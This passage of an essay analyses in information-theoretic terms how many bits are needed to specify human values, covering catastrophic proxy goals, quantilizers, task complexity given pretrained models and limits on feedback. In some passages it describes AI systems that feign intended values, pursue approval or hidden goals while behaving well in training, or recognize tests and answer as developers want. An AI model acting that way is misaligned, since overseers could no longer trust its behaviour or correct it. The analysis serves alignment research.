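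The phone-number analogy fits the first meaning. Similar phone numbers belong to unrelated people, so a wrong digit reaches a stranger, whereas someone who loses the last digit of a latitude ends up a few metres away. The harm from an error in a text therefore depends on how the text is encoded. A shortest program has no redundancy, so a small change is likely to ruin it, but added redundancy can protect a text without changing its meaning. With about 200 extra bytes of a standard error-correcting code, a receiver can restore a 1,000-byte text even if any 50 of its bytes are wrong.

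Rate-distortion theory concerns the second meaning. It describes how good the recommendations can be when the writer has fewer bits and uses them as well as possible. A writer with 950 bytes would leave out whatever matters least, which probably wouldn't include consciousness.

The examples in *Value is Fragile* concern recommendations, so error-correcting codes don't answer them. They show that some omissions would be disastrous, but not that every description shorter than 1,000 bytes would lose most of the value, which a steep curve would require. A defender can reply that training won't reliably avoid the disastrous omissions. That may be true, but then the danger comes from which goals training produces, and it would remain even if a short, adequate specification existed.

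### Measuring the distance between goals

For the 1,000 questions, the obvious measure of distance was the share of wrong answers. Functions that score possible worlds have no equally obvious measure. Subtracting one function from another can mislead, because a function that doubles all of Maria's scores and adds ten differs from hers almost everywhere but leads to the same choices. When rewards arrive step by step, a designer can also add a bonus when an agent enters a state and subtract it, adjusted for delay, when the agent leaves, without changing the best policy.

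Researchers have designed distances that ignore such differences. EPIC, from Gleave and colleagues, puts two reward functions into a standard form and measures how closely they correlate over a chosen set of situations. STARC, from Skalse and colleagues, is a family of distances that track regret, the true value lost when an agent pursues a proxy instead of the real goal. In a given environment, the worst-case regret is guaranteed to be small when the STARC distance is small and large when the distance is large.

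Regret depends on what the world makes possible as well as on the two goals. Cross and colleagues mention a case in which people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b, where a and b are amounts of two good things. Suppose neither can be negative.

- If a and b can each reach 1 independently, the agent maximizes both and people lose nothing.
- If the two together can't exceed 1, the agent puts everything into b. People get a value of 1 when they could have had 2.
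- If a² + b² can't exceed 1, the agent's choice gives people 80% of the best possible value.

With a tolerance of 25% of the best value, the agent's goal is acceptable in the first and last of these worlds but not in the second. Which goals are acceptable therefore depends on the environment as well as on how much regret is allowed.

### Theorems about catastrophic matches

Cross and colleagues study whether a closeness test can exclude every disastrous goal. In their model, developers train an agent until its value function g is similar enough to the human value function f to pass a test, and then the agent optimizes the world for g. As its power grows, probability concentrates on the states that g rates highest. They call g catastrophic if the average human value then falls to the lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and optimization method. If human value is only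 sure to end at or below some level η, they call g η-catastrophic. They describe the gap between η and the best possible value as the maximum regret, but because η is a ceiling on what people get, the loss is at least as large as that gap.

In the simplest case, the world has a finite number of states, and both functions score each state from 0 to 1. The test limits the share of states on which the two functions disagree. If f never reaches 1, meaning that people consider no state perfect, and f isn't the same everywhere, then a catastrophic function can pass any test that allows even one wrong state. The proof uses a function that gives a score of 1 to the state people like least and matches f on every other state.

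They illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction with two switches. People give a score of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three settings but gives the crash a score of 1 passes any test that allows a quarter of the states to be wrong. With 30 switches there would be about a billion settings, and the test would have to rule out disagreement about even one of them.

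The result is less bleak if people consider some states perfect. Suppose that f takes at least three different values and that m states out of a total of |X| have a score of 1. A catastrophic function can pass only if the permitted share of disagreement is at least

$$\frac{m+1}{|X|},$$

because it has to downgrade every perfect state as well as promote a terrible one. If people considered half of all states perfect, a function would have to be wrong about more than half of them to be catastrophic. However, the definition requires every method of optimizing to end in disaster, so a function can escape the label and still lead some agents to a terrible state.

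The second world is continuous, like the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both functions are continuous, and both reach 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. A function passes the test if, at a randomly sampled state, the chance that the two functions differ by more than α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every human value function, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic function passes. They build it by copying the human value function and adding a spike that rises to 1 at the worst state and is thin enough to pass the test. Changing the sampling distribution doesn't help, as long as it has a probability density. If the developers tested only the worst state, no passing function could be fully catastrophic, but for any level above 0, some passing function would still push human value below it.

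In the third model, human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and more of any attribute is always better. The agent cares about the same attributes and prefers more of each, but may trade them off at different rates. Earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified conditions under which leaving out one attribute is always catastrophic. This model leaves none out, so its test is much stricter. If the feasible combinations are bounded, an η-catastrophic function passes the test exactly when people give a value of η or less to some optimizing state, meaning a state where nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another.

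For example, an agent might run a restaurant and care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. At one extreme, it serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. This is an optimizing state, so some mixture of the two correct attributes would make the agent choose it. Fully catastrophic functions are possible only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, and some equally unusual shapes rule out even partial catastrophes.

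These theorems show that bad matches exist, but not that they are common. Cross and colleagues call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect most natural functions that pass a strict test to suit people well. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each function. They could assign higher probabilities to simpler functions, but they point out that the choice of universal machine could then make the probability of any given function as large or small as one likes.

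The spiked function isn't much more complex than f, either. If running time doesn't matter, any program for f needs only a short addition to give the worst world the top score and score every other world as f does. Requiring the goal to have a short description would therefore do little to exclude the spiked function.

### The mistakes that training makes

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the fragility argument considers the wrong kind of mistake. She says human faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose looks wrong, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. Training on a lot of data usually leads to many small errors instead, and Grace says she can't describe a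 slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She questions whether an AI that valued satisfaction a little more than joy would be a moral disaster.

The restaurant agent is a partial answer, since it has the right attributes and only the exchange rate between them is wrong. But the theorem allows any exchange rate, even an extreme one, so we can learn little from it about slight errors. In the example with a + 2b, a small change in the weights would cause no loss in the first world, and none in the second unless it reversed which good counts for more. In the third, the loss would be very small.

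A face generator also has an easier job than an agent that optimizes, because it only has to produce typical faces. An optimizer searches for the states that score highest, so it tends to find states whose scores are too high because of an error. For example, a search for the image that a face detector scores highest can end in a pattern that nobody would take for a face. Grace therefore gives good evidence that learned values would be accurate in ordinary cases, but weaker evidence about the extreme cases that a powerful agent would seek out.

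Grace says the distance could be large even after good training if a system understood its situation and pretended to have the intended values while pursuing others, which could be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her points or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them.

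Grace also argues that the target is a region, since reflection might lead different people, or even the same person, to somewhat different values. If Maria would be content with a future shaped by another decent person's values, a programmer doesn't need the bits that distinguish her values from that person's. The programmer also doesn't need bits to specify the order in which she hears the arguments, if any order would lead her to acceptable values.

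### Where to set the bar

By Grace's own standard, an AI's departure from your values is fine if the result is no worse than what you should expect without AI, where other people's values would shape much of the future anyway. She adds that the departure could still be a huge loss if a future determined by your own values would be far better than one somebody else chose.

Arbital sets an absolute bar, which it calls "adequate" value, and suggests 90% of the potential value or even 20%. Applying such a percentage requires a view about the best possible future. If that future would fill billions of galaxies with happy people, a flourishing Earth with nobody elsewhere might achieve far less than 1% of its value. Most people wouldn't call that a catastrophe, but it would fall below even the 20% bar.

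*No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from the research group Forethought, argues that a near-best future is a narrow target. A world could be free, rich and pleasant for the people in it and still miss most of the achievable value because of one moral mistake, for example in how it treats digital minds. This is plausible if the value of the future is like a product of many factors. With ten factors, scoring 90% on each gives only 35% of the maximum, and scoring zero on any one gives nothing. If the factors add up instead, scoring 90% on each gives 90%, and scoring zero on one loses only a tenth. Yudkowsky's claim that a single omission can destroy all value also depends on value being something like a product, at least for the omissions he has in mind.

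The lower bound that Marklund and colleagues proved depends strongly on the bar, in their case the safety threshold V†. With the figures that gave about 4 million bits for a threshold of 0.5, the bound is about 20,000 bits for 0.01, 530,000 for 0.1 and 8.5 million for 0.9. The designer, the preferences and the environment are the same each time, so the bits needed by someone who wants only to beat a nearly worthless outcome and someone who wants a near-perfect one could differ by a factor of about 400 because of the threshold alone.

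An argument that catastrophe is likely because human values take a very large number of bits to specify depends on the number needed to avoid catastrophe, rather than the number needed to reach the best future. If value is fragile, the two numbers are much closer, because almost every goal that narrowly misses the best future leads to a terrible one. If value is not fragile, reaching the best future may take millions of bits and avoiding catastrophe very few.

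### Optimizing power and correction

The theorems about catastrophic functions concern an agent whose power grows without limit. A weaker agent can do well with the same imperfect goal. One of the paper's examples, the Boltzmann optimizer, gives each state x a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{k\,g(x)},$$

where p(x) is its initial probability and k is the agent's optimizing power. Imagine a world of about a million equally likely states. People give half of them a score of 0.9 and half 0.2, and they give one further state a score of 0. The agent agrees with people about every state but the last, which it gives a score of 1.

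| Optimizing power k | Average human value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.86 |
| 131 | 0.46 |
| 200 | Less than 0.001 |

The goal is the same in every row. More power helps people at first, because the agent moves away from the mediocre states, but eventually the one bad state outweighs half a million good ones. So whether a goal with one wrong score in a million is in the acceptable set depends on how hard the agent will optimize.

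Cross and colleagues suggest designs that limit this pressure. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the best-rated fraction of the options instead of taking the top one. With a fraction of 1%, it would choose among about 10,000 states in this world and choose the bad one about once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer with a fraction q makes any state at most 1/q times as likely as it was before, so an error that affects only very improbable states does little harm. The quantilizer also gives up some value when the best states are rare.

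Grace doubts that the market will favour the strongest optimizers. She describes a machine that could tidy a house using a huge number of fixed responses, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, without ever looking for strange new ways to do so. If users can't say exactly what they want, a strong optimizer will do things they don't want even on a small scale, which gives them a reason to buy something weaker. But she acknowledges incentives in the other direction, because a system that plans for itself saves its users work. She also points out that many people with objectionable values behave acceptably because it is in their interest. Incentives therefore make more goals acceptable, though probably not as many for an agent so capable that it has little to fear from anyone.

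The ability to correct errors later also widens the acceptable set. In the example with 1,000 questions, someone could send the 531-bit message first and then fix the 100 errors. Identifying which 100 answers are wrong takes about 465 bits, so the total is still about 1,000 bits. Correction doesn't reduce the information needed for an exact match, but it lets people supply that information over time and skip fixing any error that never causes trouble.

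This works only if the agent accepts the corrections. According to Arbital, complex and fragile values require ways to recover from errors, and a highly intelligent agent would have to prefer to let people modify it. So the agent must be willing to accept correction from the start, and people can add the rest later. People also have to notice the errors in time. In the million-state world, average human value is still 0.86 when k is 100, and by the time that average has halved, the agent is choosing the worst state about half the time.

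## Description length when a trained language model is given

The 465-bit message that corrects Maria's 100 wrong answers is useful only to a receiver who already has the 531-bit message. Ordinary instructions also depend on what the receiver already knows. "Be a good friend to Maria." takes 208 bits at eight bits per character, but like the list of principles about friendship, it is useful only to a reader who knows what the words mean.

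Explanations can look short for the same reason. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* quotes Robert Heinlein's retort to people who prefer simple explanations: "The lady down the street is a witch; she did it." The sentence is short only because listeners already have the concept of a witch. A simulation of her would need code for a human mind and for her powers.

Conditional complexity makes this dependence explicit. Let v represent human values and let m be the weights of a trained language model, which programs may use for free. Then

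$$K(v\text{ given }m)\ \le\ K(v)+c,\qquad K(v)\ \le\ K(m)+K(v\text{ given }m)+c.$$

The first inequality holds because a program can ignore the model. The second holds because a program can contain the whole model and run the shorter program on it.

Olmo3-32B, an openly released language model, has about 32 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take 512 billion bits, so K(v) could exceed K(v given m) by up to roughly that amount. Human values might take ten million bits to specify without the model and 300 with it. If nothing in the weights helps, the two numbers might be nearly equal. Both are well defined for a given v, reference machine and model, but evidence that one is small may not be evidence that the other is.

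### Two numbers in one argument

People who disagree about how many bits it takes to specify human values are sometimes discussing different quantities. The forum post *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* presents a lower bound on the bits that agents must exchange to agree on a set of objectives, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of objectives. One commenter supposed that human values are complex and fragile, but that a learner could deduce almost all of them from pretraining data, the text on which developers first train a language model. Developers would then only have to give the model a pointer to those values. The reply was that a pointer is an index into a large space of hypotheses, and that the bound applies "regardless of where the bits are paid". The commenter answered that some bits are much easier to supply than others, since 30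 trillion tokens come to about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store.

Both sides have a point. Pretraining can't reduce the total, but it can greatly reduce what developers still have to supply afterwards.

The argument that training supplies too few bits fails if it measures the bits needed, N, and the bits supplied, S, from different starting points. If N is the length of a description for a blank machine, S has to include whatever the pretraining text conveys about values. If S covers only the comparisons that people make afterwards, N has to be the number of bits still missing when the pretrained model is given. Setting 100,000 comparisons against a K(v) of a million bits measures S from the pretrained model and N from the blank machine, so it doesn't establish a shortage, though there might still be one.

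### Task complexity

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on examples, comparisons or rewards, which is called post-training. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in 2023, after they had trained a pretrained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. According to this hypothesis, models learn almost all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mostly teaches them which style of answer to use. "Alignment" here means fitting a model to a task, not giving it good goals.

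*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) restates the hypothesis in bits. It defines a task by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function that rates each output. In grade-school maths, an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the scoring function gives 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. A program's score is the average rating of its outputs over the input distribution.

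The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. In the conditional version, the program can also use the weights m:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{|P|:\text{score}(P)\ge\delta\},\qquad C(T_\delta\mid m)=\min_P\{|P|:\text{score}(P\text{ with }m)\ge\delta\}.$$

The information a pretrained model contains about a task is the difference between the task's complexity without the model and its complexity with it. As in rate-distortion theory, description length trades off against accuracy, but here accuracy is an average over many inputs instead of closeness to one string. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have high complexity without a pretrained model and low complexity with one.

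Vergara-Browne and colleagues chose Python as the reference machine and didn't count library code toward a script's length, even the code of libraries for running language models. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by putting a whole solution into a library, which would recreate the one-bit machine M. They avoided this, and the most specialized library they used compresses text with a language model.

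They built short programs in three ways:

- **Data:** the program contains some training examples, which the model itself helps to compress, and it fine-tunes the model on them before answering any questions.
- **Parameters:** the program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves.
- **Prompts:** the program puts a few worked examples in front of each question, sometimes with an explanation of the task.

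A program's length is the length of its script plus that of the compressed data or the weights. Prompts did best among the shortest programs, data among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

The table gives results for models that had only been pretrained. Without any adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the maths problems. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

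| Model | Task | Program length in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | Maths | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | Maths | 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | English to French | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |
| Olmo3-7B | Maths | 5 million | 67.6% |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 25 million | 68.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Maths | 50 billion | 58.4% |

On the instruction-following test, every model reached its best score with somewhat more than 10 million bits. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% in maths, however long the program, so pretraining made the high scores possible.

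### How to read the numbers

Most of the 4,358-bit program is probably Python script. A script that runs the unadapted model takes 2,952 bits, and one that adds a prompt takes 3,704. If the program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, the prompt took about 650 bits. The 4,358-bit figure therefore depends heavily on how concisely Python and its libraries express a few routine steps. Bauwens and colleagues think ordinary programming languages might differ by 10,000 to 100,000 bits, which is more than the length of the whole program, so the figure means little unless the machine is also specified.

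The 50 billion bits for SmolLM3 are also misleading because a much shorter program should reach about the same score. The model has about three billion parameters, which take 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, so the 50-billion-bit program presumably replaces every weight. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues fully fine-tuned their models on a dataset that compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that contained the compressed dataset and repeated the training should need less than a thousandth of the bits. They make the same criticism of an earlier method that stores the changes from fine-tuning at one bit per parameter.

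The adapters may also need fewer bits than their stated sizes, most of which assume 16 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that an adapter for a small language model stored about two bits of random data per parameter. That is a lower bound on its capacity, so it is uncertain how many fewer bits the adapters need.

Post-training raised SmolLM3's best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the post-trained models, whereas Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits to reach its best maths score before post-training.

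The information moved into the weights. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, about 150 gigabytes, and included training material for both the maths and the instruction tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that including this material could partly explain the effect, and they ran the comparison on two further tasks to separate out its influence. A statement of how many bits a task needs "given the model" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stage of training.

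Critics of the hypothesis had reported that a small amount of fine-tuning often doesn't bring a model to its best performance. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) concluded that the hypothesis may oversimplify how models develop skills. The new definition is consistent with these findings because the number of bits depends on the score. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with a short program, and the next six points took about 275 times as many bits. Even the longest programs did little better than that.

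*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) raises the question of whether post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach or creates new ones. Description length can't settle this, because task complexity doesn't count running time. A short program could start a long period of training, as with AlphaZero, and produce abilities that the weights didn't contain before.

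The lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report are only upper bounds, because task complexity, like K, is uncomputable. They have no estimate of the complexity without a model, since that would require a short program for grade-school maths that uses no pretrained weights. The only upper bound their theory gives for it is the conditional length plus the length of the model, which for Olmo3-32B is hundreds of billions of bits. As a result, they can't say how much information a model contains about a task. They report the whole curve because they see no principled way to pick one length and one score that would count as "superficial".

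### What the method would need for human values

Running this experiment on human values would require a distribution of situations and a scoring function that people accept. Maths problems come with an answer key, but for values the scoring function is close to being the specification we are looking for, and task complexity doesn't count its bits. The method would measure the length of the shortest program that makes a model score well, given a standard of good conduct already supplied.

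Researchers have built standards of this kind for narrower purposes. For *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started from 66 values in Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. They generated 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values recommend different actions, and a language model judged how well each response fitted a given value. With these materials, someone could look for the shortest program that makes a model favor honesty 90% of the time. The length of that program would depend on the scenarios and the judge as much as on honesty.

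Another scoring function could reward resemblance to real people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 106 models, each given 150,000 queries, with about 95,000 responses to the World Values Survey. Most models' answers were further from those of the most similar country than any two countries' answers were from each other. Such models would score badly on resemblance, though people might approve of many of their answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that a prompt could shift some kinds of values but others required changes to the weights, so the number of bits probably varies between values even within one model.

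A score is an average over a distribution of situations, so a distribution of everyday requests would give almost no weight to the rare situations in which a model could do the most damage. There is no agreed list of the situations that a much more capable system would face.

### Approved answers and pursued goals

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 already came close to supplying a usable description of human values. The model gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and people could check those answers. He expected developers to be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use the replies as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximizing human value.

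A commenter summarized Barnett's position as a very short message containing the code "and now call GPT and ask it what's good". Another replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" also takes few bits but doesn't solve the problem. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a model inside the system could use everything the system has worked out.

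Given GPT-4, the line of code is a short description of GPT-4's answers. It is a short description of human values only if those answers fall within the acceptable set, and its length is no evidence that they do. Barnett's evidence that they do is the quality of the answers. According to an Arbital passage that he quotes, a function that learns human values from all the available evidence is plausibly much shorter than the values written out, but as of 2017 no formal proposal for such a function had survived criticism.

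Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of values matters because developers have to get the right goal into the system's preferences, which is harder than getting a single bit in. Another commenter said that the relevant quantity is the complexity of the objective given the system's model of the world, relative to other objectives that would do equally well in training.

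A small conditional complexity therefore doesn't ensure that training arrives at the intended goal. Suppose that, given everything the system has learned, it takes 40 bits to pick out "what people value" and 30 to pick out "what people will approve of". If each extra bit halves the chance that training arrives at a goal, the second goal is 1,024 times as likely as the first, even though both descriptions are short. The two goals lead to the same answers whenever people can tell good results from bad ones.

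Task complexity can express part of this difference. Suppose one task is to give approved answers in a stated set of situations, and a stricter task also requires good conduct in untested situations. Any program that solves the stricter task also solves the easier one, so the stricter task is at least as complex. However, experiments yield only upper bounds, and an upper bound on the easier task's complexity is not an upper bound on the stricter task's. If a 4,000-bit prompt gets approved answers from a model, the stricter task might take 4,000 bits or 4 billion.

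People disagree about how much evidence the first achievement provides about the second. Several commenters on Barnett's post thought it was real evidence. One knew of no basis for confidently claiming that GPT-4 was "only predicting" and not making decisions, and took success in steering a model's behaviour as evidence about control over its motivations. Another pointed out that developers choose what training penalizes. If half of the examples grade conduct, this commenter argued, training penalizes wrong preferences just as it does false beliefs, and developers can make the grading more detailed as the cruder mistakes disappear.

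A commenter who defended MIRI's view replied that bad reasoning about biochemistry tends to cause mistakes in economics too, so many kinds of training push against it, but a system that cares less about human welfare need not be worse at either subject. In the commenter's example, developers want an AI to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. An AI that wants to calculate digits of π, and believes that making diamonds now will help it do so, would act in training exactly as the developers intend, so training would not select against it.

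Vojta Kovarik took a position between these. He thought that current models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part is making powerful systems care robustly, without other goals and under much stronger optimization. He would become more optimistic if models could resist attempts to talk them out of their rules without developers adding filters to their inputs and outputs.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on 49 values, one at a time, by two methods, and measured the effect of each on all 66 values. Fine-tuning consistently moved a model towards the value it was trained on, but other values shifted as well. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Measures based on the model's internal activations reached 0.45, out of a possible maximum of about 0.89 for measures of this kind.

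A developer who trains a model on a one-sentence value can't tell from the sentence how the model will treat other values, because that depends mostly on what the model associates with the trained value. These associations were similar across the models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so developers may learn to predict them. The evidence comes only from written scenarios and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. It supports Barnett's side to the extent that training hits its target in situations like the ones tested. It doesn't show whether a model holds a value or only recognizes a test and gives the answer its developers want.

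## Information in training signals and the length of a description

Developers must supply examples or comparisons to fine-tune a model on a value. The argument that these signals contain too little information compares the bits in them, S, with the length of a description of the value, N. Both are measured in bits, but N is a Kolmogorov complexity, which is defined for a single object, while S is defined only relative to a prior.

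Kolmogorov, quoted by Grünwald and Vitányi, thought that Shannon's measure worked convincingly for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, but he did not see how to apply it to a novel. A telegraph office handles the same few messages every day and can count how often each occurs, but nobody has a list of the novels Tolstoy might have written, with a probability for each. Maria's values present the same problem. Measuring them in Shannon bits requires specifying which other values she might have had and how probable each of them was.

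### When the two measures agree

A theorem connects the two measures. Suppose that a source emits the message x with probability f(x), and that some program computes f. The average complexity of the messages is then close to the entropy of the source:

$$0\ \le\ \sum_x f(x)\,K(x)-H(X)\ \le\ K(f)+c.$$

The average complexity of a record exceeds the entropy of its source by at most K(f) + c bits, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities and c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. For records of a million fair coin tosses, K(f) is very small because every record has the same probability, so the entropy and the average complexity are both about a million bits.

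Not every S can be compared with every N. The theorem uses the entropy of the source that produced the message. S is the information that labels carry about the message, which can't exceed that entropy and may be far smaller.

K(f) can also be as large as the complexity of the messages. The source that sends either a million zeros or one particular record of tosses has an entropy of 1 bit, but its messages have an average complexity of about 500,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because any program that computes the probabilities has to contain the record. A distribution that gives all its probability to one specification v has an entropy of 0, however large K(v) is.

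On average, the two measures differ by at most a constant if the reader of the description already has the probabilities that S assumes. Grünwald and Vitányi show this for a source with finitely many possible messages, where the average of K(x given f) stays within a constant of the entropy.

### Repeated labels and television static

Suppose developers ask a million people whether it is wrong to read a friend's letters without permission, and the learner considers yes and no equally likely. If everyone answers correctly, the file of labels is a million bits long but carries 1 bit of information, because the other 999,999 labels repeat the first.

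Now suppose that each person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently of the others. The file then has an entropy of about 469,000 bits, and almost certainly a Kolmogorov complexity of about the same size. All but one of those bits record who made a mistake. A single label carries 0.531 bits about the correct answer, so someone who multiplied that by a million would conclude that the file contains 531,000 bits about a question whose answer is only one bit.

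If each pixel of the static on an untuned television is black or white at random, one minute of it at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 25 frames per second has an entropy of about 3.1 billion bits. No ordinary compression program could shorten it much, yet it carries no information about anyone's values.

The size or entropy of a dataset is only an upper limit on how much the data can convey about values. One commenter counted 10^15 bits in 30 trillion tokens of pretraining text, but much of that text records spellings, dates and football scores, and nobody knows how many of the bits concern what people care about.

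### Limits on what a signal can carry

If Y is a signal about X, the information it carries is limited by the number of answers that Y can take:

$$I(X;Y)\ \le\ H(Y)\ \le\ \log_2(\text{number of possible answers}).$$

A comparison between two responses carries at most 1 bit, no matter how long the responses are or how much thought went into the choice.

Noise lowers the limit. If people choose the wrong response with probability ε, one comparison carries at most 1 − H(ε) bits, where H is the coin entropy from the example of Maria's 1,000 answers. The limit is 0.531 bits when people are wrong 10% of the time and 0.189 when they are wrong 25% of the time. The learner gets the full amount only if it considered both answers equally likely. If it was already 90% sure of the right answer, a comparison with 10% noise gives it 0.21 bits on average. If errors are independent, n comparisons carry at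 most n(1 − H(ε)) bits, even if developers choose each question based on earlier answers.

Other signals can carry more information than a comparison. An answer on a five-point scale can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, and a written explanation of 1,000 characters might have an entropy of 1,000 bits. Most of those bits would reflect the choice of words, but the explanation could still convey much more about someone's values.

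Later processing can't add information, just as self-play added almost none to the rules of chess. This is the data-processing inequality in Shannon's theory. Developers often train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then use it to score millions more. These scores contain no more information about what people want than the comparisons did, apart from anything the reward model had learned in pretraining.

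Processing can still make better use of the information. A majority vote over the million noisy labels adds no information, but it turns answers that are each wrong 10% of the time into one that is almost certainly right.

### A lower and an upper bound on feedback

*The Alignment Bottleneck* applies these limits to its two-stage channel, which runs from a person's target to a judgment and then to feedback. One limit is how much information the judgment can contain about the target, and the other is how much the feedback can express about the judgment. The capacity C of one piece of feedback is the smaller of the two, averaged over contexts. The paper's bounds leave C as a symbol, but for a binary comparison it can't exceed 1 bit, because the feedback can't express more than that.

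The lower bound uses a set of M equally likely targets, each with its own correct action. In the simplest version, an action that is right for one target is wrong for all the others. Any learner then makes an error with probability at least

$$1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 2^20 targets and a capacity C of 1 bit per piece of feedback, the learner is wrong at least 90% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 10% would require a capacity of at least 17 bits. The number of labels doesn't appear in the formula, and the paper concludes that adding labels alone can't reduce the error below this minimum.

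This conclusion assumes that each label has its own target. That fits a service whose users all want different things and each react once, because other users' reactions can teach the system how people express themselves but not what a given user wants. It doesn't fit the question of how to specify one set of human values, where all the labels concern the same target. If the errors in n such labels are independent, their joint capacity is up to nC, and the floor drops with every label. With 2^20 possible targets and answers flipped 10% of the time, the floor reaches zero after 36 labels.

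If information about the right goal is lost before anyone gives a label, some uncertainty will remain however many labels are collected. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts single out the right goal, but people's judgments reflect only 12 of them. However many people the developers ask, the other 8 facts leave 256 goals that fit all the answers equally well. The two-stage model separates this limit on what people's judgments contain from the limit on how much people can say at once, which more labels can overcome.

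The upper bound belongs to a family of guarantees called PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern how well a trained system does on new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

$$\text{true error}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{KL(P\,\|\,Q)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how far training has moved the system's distribution over parameters, P, from a distribution Q that someone fixed before seeing the data. The paper then shows that this divergence is on average at most mC plus other terms, including the information that the context itself carries about the target. The same capacity, C, therefore appears in both bounds.

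The capacity term makes the upper bound weak. Because mC is proportional to m, dividing it by 2m leaves a constant, and the guarantee doesn't improve with more labels. For C equal to 1 bit, which is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units of the formula, this term alone allows a gap of 0.59 between the training error and the true error. A system could satisfy this guarantee while scoring perfectly in training and getting more than half of new cases wrong. Real systems may do much better, since the actual divergence can be far below its upper limit. The two bounds also apply to the same error only if the training data come from the set of targets in the lower bound and the error measure takes a particular form.

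### One bit or two

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, estimates that each comparison conveys "≈ 1-2 bits" when people also rate the strength of their preference. He gives 1 bit as the most that a plain binary comparison can convey. For graded answers, he starts from the 2.3 bits of a five-point scale and reduces them to allow for noise, which he calls a modelling assumption.

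His main result concerns two agents with different amounts of memory in the same environment. The agent with more memory can tell apart histories that look the same to the other. In a small test environment, it distinguished 781 classes of history and the other agent 289, so it has to send about log₂(781/289), or 1.4 bits per step, for the other to follow its intentions. Below that rate some intentions get lost, provided that the agents encounter the situations in which they differ.

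Nixon treats human feedback on AI as a case of this, but it fits only loosely. In his formula for alignment, the AI is the sender and the human is the receiver, so the threshold is the rate at which an AI must send messages for a person to follow its distinctions. Preference comparisons send information the other way, from the person to the AI. Judging their 1 or 2 bits per comparison by this threshold would therefore mean comparing what the person sends with what the AI needs to send. Nixon also says that the theory gives no number for a real model and a real person until someone can estimate how many classes each distinguishes.

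He adds that, because of the data-processing inequality, later processing can't improve alignment. Such processing can't add information, but it can improve behaviour, as the majority vote shows.

### A comparison in the same units

A valid comparison needs a number of bits that depends on the same probabilities as S. Let P be the learner's prior over goals and A the acceptable set. The number of bits needed is then

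$$-\log_2 P(A).$$

If the prior probability of the acceptable set is 2^−20, it has to double 20 times to reach certainty, and each doubling takes one bit. These 20 bits are the least information a learner needs on average to be sure of ending up with an acceptable goal. This assumes that the prior correctly describes how often each goal is the true one, and that the acceptable set has the same prior probability whichever goal is true.

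The table works this out for comparisons with no errors and for comparisons that people get wrong 10% of the time.

| Prior | Bits needed | Comparisons without errors | Comparisons with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
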